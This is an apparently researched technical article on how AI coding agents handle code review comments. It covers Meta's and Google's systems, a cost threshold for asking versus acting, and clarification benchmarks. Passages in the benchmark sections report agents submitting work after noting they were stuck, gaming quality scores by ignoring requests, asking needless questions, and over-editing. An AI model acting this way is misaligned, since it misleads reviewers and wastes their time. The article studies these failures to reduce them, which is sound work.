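Before the full release, Meta ran a randomized trial in which both authors and reviewers could see patches from GPT-4o. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. Reviewers said they felt they had to check the patches written in response to their comments. In a second trial, Meta collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen. Any remaining slowdown was too small to distinguish from chance, and authors applied patches about as often as before.

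Collapsing the patches saved reviewers time, but it made them less likely to notice a misreading, and they were the people who knew what the comments meant. An agent that pushes its edits can't save reviewers time this way, because its edits become part of the change they are reviewing.

### Google's confidence cut-off

Google gave reviewers the job that Meta took away from them. In the second version of its system, the reviewer sees a suggested edit while typing a comment and can reject it before it reaches the author. Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning*, report what happened to comments by human reviewers under both versions:

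| Stage | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model confident enough to suggest an edit | 34% | 49% |
| Edit gets past the reviewer | (no such step) | 33% |
| Author applies the edit | 4.9% | 7.5% |

The percentages are shares of all comments, so the 7.5% can't be compared directly with Meta's 19.7%, which leaves out comments that the system judged not actionable.

The reviewer's decision is the most direct evidence here of whether software interpreted a comment correctly, because the reviewer knows what the comment meant. Reviewers rejected about a third of the suggestions, even though the model's confidence was relatively high for all of them. The true rate of misreading could be higher, since Google counted a reviewer who did nothing as accepting, and some reviewers reworded their comments until the right edit appeared. It could also be lower, since a reviewer who objected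 to software interpreting their comments at all might reject a correct edit. Some reviewers raised this objection during early testing, partly because new engineers learn from review.

Google suggests an edit only if the model assigns it a probability above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, engineers run the model on past reviews that it did not train on and compare its edits with what developers did. They then choose the probability above which a target share of the edits match, called the target precision. Lowering the target produces more suggestions, but more of them are wrong, which wastes developers' time and erodes their trust (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023, *Resolving code review comments with ML*). Google started with a target of 70%, which early users found too cautious, then lowered it to 50% without making users less satisfied. It lowered the target again, to 40%, once reviewers could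 reject edits.

A target of 40% is tolerable only because nothing changes until a person accepts the edit. An agent that pushes without asking would need a much higher target, but it could set its cut-off in the same way, using a team's past comments. It might need several cut-offs. Google set a separate one for each programming language because the probability needed to reach a given precision varied between languages. That probability may also vary between kinds of comments.

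Google also blocks some edits regardless of the model's confidence. These include edits more than five lines from the comment, edits that only delete code, and edits that respond to the comment by adding a note to do the work later. Blocking the distant edits reduced the share of previewed suggestions that users marked as bad from 8.5% to 6.7%. Frömmgen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the blocked deletions would have been correct. An agent could recheck these kinds of edits before pushing them.

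### What makes a comment clear

Anthropic and OpenAI tell their agents to consult the user when a comment is unclear, but what developers mean by "clear" differs from what an agent needs. In *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier research, interviewed 11 engineers and surveyed 103 people with experience of code review. They concluded that a clear comment is relevant to the code change, gives enough information, and is readable and civil. In a sample of comments from open-source projects, 28.8% failed at least one of these three requirements, most often by giving too little information.

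Practitioners largely use "information" to mean the reasons for a request. Chen and colleagues give "please revert this change" as an example of an unclear comment, because the reviewer doesn't explain why. Yet software can easily act on such comments, and GPT-4o scored 99% on reversions. Conversely, "This belongs in another module, because the cart shouldn't know about dates" is relevant, polite and gives a reason, but the agent can't determine from it which module to use.

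To decide whether a comment is clear enough to act on, an agent could therefore start with the questions from *CodeReviewQA*: what kind of change the reviewer wants, where it should go, and what the result should be. Knowing why the reviewer wants the change still matters if the obvious edit doesn't work, because the agent can then look for another way to achieve the same goal or notice that the reviewer is mistaken.

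Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCRCEval*, were harsher about the comments that researchers use to train and test this software. They had people score 100 comments from each of two common datasets on nine criteria. In one dataset, CodeReviewer, 64% of the comments scored below 6 out of 10 for practical advice on fixing the problem, and 57% did so for explaining it. Lu and colleagues concluded that fewer than 10% of the comments across the two datasets were good enough for automation. However, they were judging whether software should learn to write such comments. They also marked down brief ones such as "Remove this" partly because the author of the code could not ask a follow-up question, which an agent usually can.

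The vendors' rules depend on the agent noticing when a comment is unclear, and software is only moderately good at that. The best version of Chen and colleagues' detector averaged 73% balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to clear and unclear comments.

### Agents that can search the repository

The models in most of these tests saw only a short piece of code. Lin and colleagues removed comments that nobody could understand without more context, such as "ditto." Newer studies give the models some of the access an agent has.

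In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) had agents revise code in response to human comments, using tools for finding related code and detecting defects. A team of specialized agents did no better than one agent with all the tools. The result is weaker evidence about today's agents because all of those tested ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The scoring also makes misreadings hard to see. Li and colleagues measured how closely the code resembled the developer's version and had a language model count the remaining quality problems. An agent could do well on that count by writing tidy code that ignored the reviewer's request.

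*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) has a better way to score edits. It turns a reviewer's comment into an automated test and runs that test on the code from before and after the developer's fix. A coding agent then edits the code using the comment, without seeing the test. Any edit that passes counts as correct, even if it looks nothing like the developer's. This works well for the crash comment but not for the module comment.

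The benchmark is mainly meant to compare software that writes review comments, with a coding agent carrying out the advice. It includes only cases where the agent can pass the test when working from the human comment, so that later failures can be attributed to the advice. This suits the benchmark's purpose, but it removes the comments that the agent misread, which a study of misreading would need.

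The percentages in this section therefore mostly describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Like the labeling results, they probably understate what current agents can do. Current agents should improve least on comments where only the reviewer knows the missing fact, as may be true of the module comment.

### The comments missing from the tests

The larger gap in the evidence is on comments that call for no edit. Most datasets pair each comment with the edit that followed, and researchers remove the pairs that don't fit. Guo and colleagues dropped 663 of their 2,000 pairs because the edit did not match the comment. At Meta, the experts rejected about 2,100 of the first 5,000. Google trained its model on comments that the author had answered with "Done," which increased the number of comments it could resolve by more than 20%. Lin and colleagues kept 13% of the examples, removing comments that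 were unclear, that developers had ignored, or that had not asked for a change.

This filtering is reasonable for teaching a model to write edits or testing how well it does so. But leaving the code alone is never the right answer in these tests. They leave out comments like "Good explanation", so a model that would rewrite a function in response to one loses no points.

The effect could be large. Suppose a third of comments call for no edit, roughly the combined share of discussion and false positives at Nova, the cloud-computing project from the previous section. If an agent edits the code after every comment and reads 79% of the real requests correctly, then out of 100 comments it would make about 53 correct edits, 14 wrong ones and 33 that nobody wanted. Only about half of its edits would be right, compared with its test score of 79%. The one-third is a guess, since some of the questions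 at Nova were probably polite requests.

Meta's trial of its actionability filter is a rare direct measurement of how often software reads review comments correctly. The published scores imply that about half of the 240 comments needed no code change and that GPT-4o misclassified roughly 22% of those as actionable. At Meta, such a mistake produces a patch that the author can ignore, but an agent with permission to push would add an unwanted edit to the pull request.

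To fill the gap, researchers have to find out what the reviewer wanted. Collecting comments that no edit followed isn't enough, because some of those are requests that the author ignored or refused. A team could do this on a small scale by asking its reviewers to label some of their recent comments, including those that led to no edit, with the response they wanted. It could then run the agent on the same comments, without showing it what happened next, and count how often the agent edits code that the reviewer wanted left alone.

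## Weighing the cost of asking against the cost of guessing

Suppose a reviewer writes, "This crashes when the cart is empty," and the agent thinks it 85% likely that the reviewer wants the discount function to return zero. Whether it should make the edit or ask first also depends on how much time a wrong fix or a question would take up. A wrong fix could waste an hour of the team's time, while a question might take the reviewer five minutes. If the doubt were over a variable's name, the question would take up more time than the mistake.

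### Deriving the threshold

The choice depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the agent's best reading of the comment is right;
- L, the loss from a misreading, including the time people spend noticing, undoing and redoing the edit and any harm it does in the meantime;
- A, the cost of asking, including the time someone spends answering and the cost of any delay;
- r, the probability that the answer settles the matter.

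L and A have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of people's time. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. If the agent acts, it loses nothing when the reading is right and L when it is wrong. The average cost is (1 − p)L.
2. If the agent asks, it always pays A. With probability r, the answer settles the matter and the agent makes the right edit. Otherwise it falls back on its best reading, at an average cost of (1 − p)L. The total is A + (1 − r)(1 − p)L.
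3. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)L < A + (1 − r)(1 − p)L.
4. Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves r(1 − p)L < A.
5. Dividing by rL and rearranging gives p > 1 − A/(rL).

The right-hand side is the ask-or-act threshold. When the probability that the agent has read the comment correctly is above this threshold, acting costs less on average than asking. The effort of making the correct edit doesn't affect the threshold, because the agent has to make that edit either way.

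*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) applies the same reasoning to machines that read printed characters. Such a machine should refuse to guess when the probability that its best guess is right falls below a cut-off set by the relative costs of an error and a refusal. With r = 1, the formula above is Chow's rule.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to office software. A program called LookOut read a user's email and could set up a calendar appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. It chose using two thresholds for the probability that the user wanted help. LookOut did nothing when that probability was low, acted when it was very high, and asked when it was in between.

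The best reading of a review comment can be that it calls for no action, as with "For next time, we have a helper for this." "Acting" in the formula therefore means doing whatever the best reading calls for, whether that is an edit, a reply or nothing.

### Three worked examples

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. They are based on the assumptions that a question takes five minutes (A = 5) and that the answer always settles the matter (r = 1).

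| Comment | L in minutes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable used in one function | 4 | Below 0, so always act |
| Fix a defect | 60 | 0.917 |
| Redesign part of the change | 480 | 0.990 |

For the rename, even an agent that is 30% sure should go ahead, because it loses 2.8 minutes on average by guessing and five by asking. For the crash, an agent that is 85% sure should ask, because it loses nine minutes on average by guessing. At 95% it should act, because it then loses three. For the redesign, an agent that is 97% sure should still ask, because a 3% chance of wasting a working day is an average loss of more than 14 minutes.

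The threshold depends heavily on L, which people can only estimate roughly. It falls to 0.833 if a wrong defect fix wastes 30 minutes and rises to 0.958 if it wastes two hours. L is also an average over very different outcomes. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of wrong fixes, which waste 20 minutes each, while the other 5% reach shoppers and waste 820 minutes each. The average is 60 minutes, and the fixes that reach shoppers account for about two-thirds of it. A team that estimates L from the misreadings it remembers catching in review will leave those out and set the threshold too low.

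### Changing the costs

The agent can often lower L, the cost of a misreading. If it puts the crash fix in its own commit and states its assumption in the thread, the reviewer can reject the fix without untangling it from other edits. If this cuts L from 60 minutes to 15, the threshold drops from 0.917 to 0.667, and the agent that was 85% sure can now act. This works only if someone notices the mistake. If the reviewer overlooks one misreading in five, and those still cost 60 minutes, L is 24 minutes and the threshold is 0.792.

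Batching questions lowers A, because a message interrupts the reviewer once however many questions it contains. If the interruption takes four minutes and each answer takes one, three questions take 15 minutes when sent separately and seven when sent together. Once the agent has to send a message anyway, adding a question takes one more minute, which raises the threshold to 0.983 for the defect and 0.75 for the rename. An agent that would never interrupt someone about a name should therefore ask about a name it is unsure of when it is already sending a message.

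A is higher when the reviewer is away. If waiting until the next day sets the team back the equivalent of 30 minutes, A rises from five minutes to 35. The threshold for the defect then falls to 0.417, but the threshold for the redesign is still 0.927. The agent can limit the delay by working on other comments, or by preparing a patch for each reading of the comment and applying the right one when the answer arrives. The reviewer's absence can also raise L if someone else can approve the merge before the reviewer sees the mistake.

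Slow answers may be getting more common. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at the company rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Both A and r depend on whom the agent asks. The user may answer at once but have only an even chance of knowing what the reviewer meant. With r = 0.5, the threshold for the defect falls from 0.917 to 0.833, because asking is less useful when the answer may not settle the matter. The agent should ask whichever person gives the larger r(1 − p)L − A, the average saving from the question.

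Meta already uses thresholds that vary with the source of a change. Its RADAR system approves some changes without a human reviewer, using a model that ranks them by their risk of causing an incident in live software. By default, only the lowest-risk 5% of changes written by people qualify. In some parts of the company, the limit is 20% for most AI tools and 50% for automated tasks with a good record. To be eligible, such a task must go 60 days without causing an incident, and people must rarely revert or reject its changes. Approved automated changes also wait before merging so that a person can reject them, which lowers L.

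Adams and colleagues report that engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes. RADAR selects the changes it rates safest, so the comparison doesn't show that its reviews are better than people's. Meta also estimates the risk of an incident rather than the chance of misreading a comment, but a team could similarly vary its thresholds for asking or acting.

### Whether agents notice that they should ask

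Researchers have mostly used incomplete task descriptions, rather than review comments, to test whether agents recognize when they are unsure. A review comment is usually shorter than a task description and points to particular lines, so the rates below may not apply to review comments.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) that people had judged complete. GPT-4o rewrote each one with much of the detail removed. A second model played the user, answering questions from the original issue and indicating when the answer wasn't there. In one experiment, each agent received either the complete or the shortened version of an issue and could ask questions. The table shows how often each agent asked nothing about a shortened issue ("missed") and how often it asked about a complete one ("needless").

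| Model | Told it may ask: missed | Told it may ask: needless | Told asking is critical: missed | Told asking is critical: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The stronger instruction made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 both missed fewer questions and asked fewer needless ones. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, missed questions fell by 71 percentage points, but needless ones rose by 36. If half of all tasks are incomplete, that tradeoff is worthwhile when a missed question does more than about half as much harm as a needless one. It would be worthwhile for most defects but not for small renames.

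When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved shortened issues at 89% of the rate it achieved on complete ones. It usually explored the code first, then asked about what it couldn't find. Qwen asked 50% more questions to get about the same amount of information. For an agent handling review comments, reading the repository first is almost always worthwhile because it can raise p without taking anyone's time.

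Giving a separate agent the decision about whether to ask also seems to help. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) used one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a similar set of shortened issues, the pair solved 69.4% of tasks, while a single agent solved 61.2%. The pair asked more on complex tasks than on simple ones.

Some gaps become visible only after work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, most with three to five pieces of information missing, ambiguous or contradictory. To pass a task, an agent had to ask about all of them. Four leading models solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three tries when given all the information at the start, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide when to ask.

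OpenAI's models rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of one class of failures, it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. An accurate p would not have helped in those cases, because the agent didn't act on its own report that it was stuck.

Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3, well above its result in the original paper, so the leaderboard scores can be compared with each other but not with the paper's. The ranking appears to count solved tasks, which rewards finding every gap but doesn't penalize needless questions. The improvement therefore shows that agents miss fewer of the questions they need to ask, but it doesn't show whether they still ask too many.

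Trinh and colleagues do measure both errors with a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps it asks about. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions scores about 15%. Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a team should care more about recall when L is large and more about precision when L is small. An agent with the highest Ask-F1 could still ask too many questions about names and too few about redesigns.

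Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each useful question, lost 0.1 for each useless one, and received a further reward for the share of gaps it found. Without that further reward, asking a question raised the expected score if the question had more than a 25% chance of being useful. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and training on programming tasks improved its questions on database tasks, so it had learned more than which database details are usually missing. Training an agent this way for code review would build a ratio of A to L into the model, so the developer would need to choose a ratio that suits code review.

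### How many questions, and when

Agents differ in how much of a person's time they use to get the same information. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, made 2,250 ambiguous tasks from 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user answered the questions of eleven agents. The two in the table found very different shares of the missing conditions:

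| Agent | Missing conditions clarified | Average turn at which it clarified them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 95% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.4 |

GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked one, waited for the answer, and then asked another. Li, Wu and Chang found that Qwen2.5-Coder did this mostly because it failed to plan ahead, although asking one at a time makes sense when the second question depends on the first answer.

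Vague words caused more trouble than missing information. Without clarification, GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the tasks with a vague term and about 10% of the others. Reviewers also write vague comments, such as "Clean this up". No detail is obviously missing from that comment, so an agent may not notice that it is guessing.

Asking early seems to work better than asking along the way. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without asking anything, 49% after asking and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. When it could ask and code in any order, it completed 26%. The same change from asking first to asking at any point lowered GLM-5.3 Flash's rate from 39% to 13%. This may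 be because the agents mixed up new answers with assumptions they had already written into the code.

These were new programs, far larger than most changes made in response to a review comment. But an agent facing five comments on the same function has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It can read all five, send its questions together and start on the edits that don't depend on the answers.

SWE-Clar also gives a rough idea of r. When the client had fully stated a requirement, the nine models later described it completely and correctly 82% to 94% of the time. With r = 0.82, the threshold for the defect falls only from 0.917 to 0.898, so an agent that sometimes misunderstands the answer should still ask in nearly the same cases. A reviewer who replies "the usual one" or doesn't reply would lower r much more.

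### Keeping only the questions that change the program

A model can easily think of dozens of questions about a short request, such as which item gets the leftover cent when a function spreads a discount over the items in a cart. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) let the model generate such questions, then discard those whose answers would make no difference.

1. The model writes two plausible answers, such as "the first item" and "the most expensive item."
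2. It drops the question if it has nothing to do with what the program must do, or if the request already answers it. To claim that the request does, it must quote the relevant text.
3. For each answer, it writes three programs.
4. It runs all six programs on the same inputs, at least seven of them. An answer has a stable result for an input only if at least two of its three programs agree, which reduces the effect of a bug in one of them.
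5. It keeps the question if the two answers give different stable results for at least one input.

Splitting a $1 discount across three items shows the difference here, because the extra cent lands on a different item. The agent wouldn't need to ask whether to use a loop or a built-in function, since the totals come out the same. After each reply from the user, the agent checks which remaining questions it still needs to ask.

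Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with three other methods on 499 programming tasks, 80 of which needed no clarification. They averaged the results over agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Needed questions missed | Questions asked that were needless |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to decide | 81% | 58% |
| Ask or Assume | 76% | 67% |
| ClarifyGPT | 72% | 83% |
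| CONTRA | 62% | 55% |

"Needless" questions include repeated ones and any that weren't on the benchmark's list, so some may have been reasonable. ClarifyGPT writes several programs from the same request and asks a question when they behave differently, but a bug in one program can also cause a difference. CONTRA did best on both measures but still missed most of the needed questions. With GPT-5-mini, skipping the behavior test cut the share of missed questions from 65% to 61% but raised the share of needless ones from 64% to 72%.

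The final programs improved much less than the questions. With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 64.6% of incomplete tasks, compared with 62.5% when it decided for itself what to ask. Perhaps the agents often guessed correctly when they didn't ask. CONTRA checks whether an answer would matter, but not how likely the agent is to know it already, so it can keep a question even when p is high enough for the agent to act without asking.

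In code review, the test has a larger gap because it ignores design choices that don't change the program's behavior. If a reviewer writes "This belongs in another module," CONTRA would discard the question of which module, even though a wrong guess could take a lot of work to undo. The test suits comments about what the program does, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether to ask about its design.

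Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that reports the agent's choices after it has finished. On 40 small tasks, the share of reported choices that explained what the request had left open rose from 4% to 60%, and the share that named an alternative rose from 7% to 48%. Such a report lowers L by showing people where to look for misreadings, though it doesn't prevent them.

### What developers tell their models about asking

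Anthropic and OpenAI both treat asking as a trade-off in the general principles they publish for their models' behavior. In its constitution (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But waiting for a person during long autonomous work can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic also tells Claude to look for ways to ask a question and keep working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

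OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) distinguishes between conversation and agentic work. In a low-stakes conversation, the model should usually give a plausible answer and state its assumptions. When it acts as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should lean toward caution and limit irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

Anthropic gives more attention to the cost of asking, and OpenAI to the irreversible harm from a wrong guess. Both approaches lead to similar behavior for most review comments, since a commit on an unmerged branch is easy to reverse. They could differ over a large redesign, which is reversible but may waste hours. Neither company gives a figure for how sure the model should be before it acts without asking.

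There is little data on how often agents stop to ask questions in ordinary use. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The comparison doesn't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments, or how often it should have asked but didn't.

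### When the agent's confidence is unreliable

The agent may not have a trustworthy value of p to put into the formula. A model that reports 95% confidence may be right only 70% of the time. Its confidence is calibrated if it has correctly understood about 95% of the comments for which it reports 95% confidence. If the true figure is 70%, acting on the defect comment loses an average of 18 minutes instead of the three calculated from 95%, and acting on the redesign loses 144.

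A model's rating of its own uncertainty isn't necessarily a probability. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open and must ask for clarification once the score reaches a set limit. A score of 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice. Scoring requests this way may help the agent notice gaps, but a score of 0.1 for a review comment doesn't establish that the agent's reading is 90% likely to be right.

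*Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* instead estimates uncertainty at each step from signals available through the model's API. The agent retries low-confidence steps, which improved results and reduced average uncertainty by 6% to 20% across three models. Retrying is useful for catching slips, but the agent can also become more certain of the same misreading.

The objection is right about raw confidence scores, but it matters less when a mistake would be very minor or very serious. The agent should make the local rename whatever p is. To justify starting the redesign without asking, it would have to misread at most about 1% of such comments. To be 95% confident of that, a team would need to see it handle around 300 in a row without a misreading. Few teams have such a record, so the agent should ask about redesigns however sure it says it is.

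Between those extremes, the team can estimate p from the agent's record instead of its stated confidence. If the agent correctly read 80% of the past defect comments on which it reported 95% confidence, then p is about 0.8 for the next one. Google uses the same principle to set its cut-off for suggested edits. About 35 comments in a row without a misreading would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that p is above the defect threshold of 0.917.

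Meta's RADAR doesn't rely on stated confidence alone either. Its reviewing model must rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10, but a single warning sign in the code or a high score from the separate risk model still sends the change to a person. A team with no record yet could similarly let the agent act on a defect comment only if the agent reports high confidence, an existing test specifies the behavior the reviewer wants, and the fix is in a separate commit.

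## Exact edits, style, naming and documentation

Comments that correct a spelling, ask for a clearer variable name or object to a missing space are the strongest candidates for an agent to act on without asking. The agent is likely to read them correctly because they often contain the wanted result. Formatters, which rewrite code into a fixed layout, and linters, which flag code that breaks a list of rules, can check some of these edits. A wrong edit does little harm because another commit can undo it in a minute.

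### How developers use suggested changes

An agent can be surest of what a reviewer wants when the reviewer writes the replacement code, as in about 13% of the comments that Guo and colleagues sampled. For *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?*, Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej (2025) collected 8,672 suggested changes from 46 GitHub repositories. Two people labeled the 2,332 that came with a meaningful explanation in English and agreed on 1,775. Of those 1,775, 48.5% improved the code, for example by simplifying it, 26.4% changed documentation, 17.1% changed style and 8% fixed defects. Trivial edits are probably more common than these figures suggest, because reviewers have little reason to explain a spelling correction.

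*Understanding the Impact of GitHub Suggested Changes on Recommendations between Developers* (Brown and Parnin, 2020) measured how often code authors accepted individual suggestions, which Bouraffa and colleagues did not. Authors accepted 59.6% of 17,712 suggestions in 22 projects, but only 0.9% of the code that reviewers pasted into ordinary comments. Both figures count only code that later appeared in the file exactly as the reviewer wrote it, so a suggestion that the author reworked counts as rejected. Code in an ordinary comment may be only a sketch, which could explain much of the gap. Nearly half of the suggestions came from one project, the keyboard firmware QMK.

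Even with those caveats, an agent that applied every suggestion would apply far more than authors do. A suggested change makes clear what the reviewer wants, but the user may still disagree with it. Who makes the suggestion also matters. In Bouraffa and colleagues' survey, 54.4% of pull request authors said they were more likely to accept a suggestion from a member of the organization that owns the project, while only 8.8% said the same of first-time contributors.

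The evidence is less clear on whether suggestions help a pull request get merged. Bouraffa and colleagues found that projects merged 76.2% of pull requests with suggestions and 65.7% of those without, while Brown and Parnin found almost identical rates. Bouraffa and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the gap they found: reviewers may take the trouble to write suggestions when they already want to merge. Both studies found that pull requests with suggestions took longer.

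### What reviewers ask for to make code readable

Most requests about style, naming and documentation arrive as ordinary comments. For *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024), Oliveira, Santos and colleagues read 2,401 comments from 363 open-source Java projects and found that 42% were about making code easier to understand. They classified 385 of these and checked whether the code's author made the change. For the accepted requests, they searched the 1,315 rules of four popular linters for one that could have caught the problem.

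| What the reviewer objected to | Share of requests | Accepted | Accepted requests a linter could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or poor documentation | 22% | 83% | 20% |
| A bad name | 20% | 91% | 10% |
| Complex or long-winded logic | 18% | 77% | 30% |
| Unnecessary code | 13% | 84% | 51% |
| Formatting | 11% | 88% | 68% |
| Wording or spelling of text in the program | 8% | 84% | 0% |
| Logging | 5% | 83% | 13% |
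| A value that should be a named constant | 2% | 67% | 50% |

Authors accepted 84% of readability requests overall, compared with 66% of a sample of other comments. Developers later permanently reversed only two of the 323 resulting edits. An agent that carries out a readability request is therefore unlikely to make a change its user would have refused.

Linters cover most formatting complaints but few about names. A linter can check that a name starts with a capital letter, but not that `getDates` returns a date range. This limitation matters little when the reviewer supplies the new name. If the reviewer writes only "unclear name," the agent has to invent one and should flag its choice. Even a supplied name may not be final. One reviewer asked for `module_uuid` to be renamed `assembly_uuid`, and the author settled on `assemblyId`.

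Agents also create some of this work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 214 agent-written pull requests that people had revised and found that 27.1% needed restructuring. It concludes that agents often fail to meet a project's own style rules. Before editing, an agent should check the project's formatter settings and the neighboring code, because a fix in the wrong style will draw another comment.

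### Apply the edit and change nothing else

For a suggested change, the agent can follow a fixed procedure:

1. **Check that the suggestion still fits.** The lines may have changed since the reviewer wrote it. The agent also confirms that the commenter has the authority to direct changes, and reads the surrounding text for further requests.
2. **Copy the replacement text.** The agent puts the reviewer's exact characters in place of the old lines. Rewriting them from memory would give it a chance to "improve" them.
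3. **Run the checks.** These are the formatter, the linter, the build and the tests.
4. **Compare the result with the suggestion.** If any other line has changed, the agent undoes that change unless the suggestion cannot work without it.
5. **Commit.** The agent can give each suggestion its own commit. According to GitHub's *Incorporating feedback in your pull request*, people can also batch several suggestions into one, and GitHub credits each reviewer as a co-author.

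Step 4 exists because models tend to change more than they need to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. For one bug that needed a single changed line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same tests. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195, which roughly means that models changed a fifth of the function beyond what the repair required.

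Asking the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" cut the excess to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. But in *CROCODIL* (2026), which used code from pull requests to real Rust projects, a prompt asking for the smallest possible edit did not consistently make edits smaller. The instruction is worth including because it is easy to add, but comparing the edit with the suggestion is more reliable, and a simple program can do it.

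### Four small edits that can go wrong

A reviewer quoted by Bouraffa and colleagues wrote "Should use new style for new members" beside a suggested change that renames a variable from `addrKnown` to `m_addr_known`. The suggestion changes only the line that declares the variable, so the program won't compile if other lines still use the old name. The agent should update those lines too and mention them in the commit message. It should not rename older variables, because the reviewer asked for the new style only in new ones.

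In a language such as Python, a leftover use of the old name may cause an error only when that line runs, so the agent should search for the old name even if the tests pass. If fixing the other lines involves a real choice, such as what callers should do with a new kind of result, the comment is no longer an exact edit and the agent should ask.

**"Call this `applyDiscount`, not `doDiscount`."** The rename is harmless if only the checkout code uses the function. But if the shop's mobile app, which lives in another repository, also calls it by name, the function is part of a public interface, the set of names and formats that other programs rely on. Renaming it can then break the app even if every test in the checkout repository passes.

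Agents seem to need particular care with refactoring. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched edits to Python projects for changes that could break code elsewhere, such as renamed functions and altered parameters. They found at least one such change in 3.45% of file edits by agents and 7.40% of those by people. For refactoring, however, the agents' rate was higher, at 6.72% compared with 4.36%. The researchers could not tell whether anyone used the altered functions, so the number of real breakages is lower.

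The agent is unsure whether the reviewer knew about the app. If a wrong guess would waste two hours and a question takes five minutes, the agent should be about 96% sure before renaming the function. It could also keep `doDiscount` as a second name for the function so that the app keeps working, but the reviewer might not want the extra code.

**"Spell out `amt` as `amount`. Same elsewhere."** The edit is exact, but "elsewhere" could mean the rest of the function, the file, the pull request or the whole codebase. Lin and colleagues left such comments out of their tests. Oliveira and colleagues discarded comments such as "ditto" and "same here," about 1% of their sample, because finding the comment each one referred to would have taken too long. *Review4Repair* (2020), which trained software to repair code using review comments, also removed "here too" and "same as above" as irrelevant.

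The closest evidence is *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents one rename from a real Java project and measured how well they found the developer's related renames. OpenAI's Codex, running on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, found 73% of them, but only 28% of its renames matched the developer's. At those rates, an agent that should rename 24 things would rename about 18 of them and 45 others. Another agent ran a search-and-replace from `doc` to `document` across a whole project and made over 3,700 needless renames.

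Agents can also stop too early. In the data-processing project Apache Flink, a developer changed "JoinHint" to "QueryHint" in 24 names across 39 files, but left public methods such as `getAllJoinHints` unchanged. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, renamed only six of the 24. The first rename gave no sign that public methods were exempt, so even a stronger model would have had to infer that or ask.

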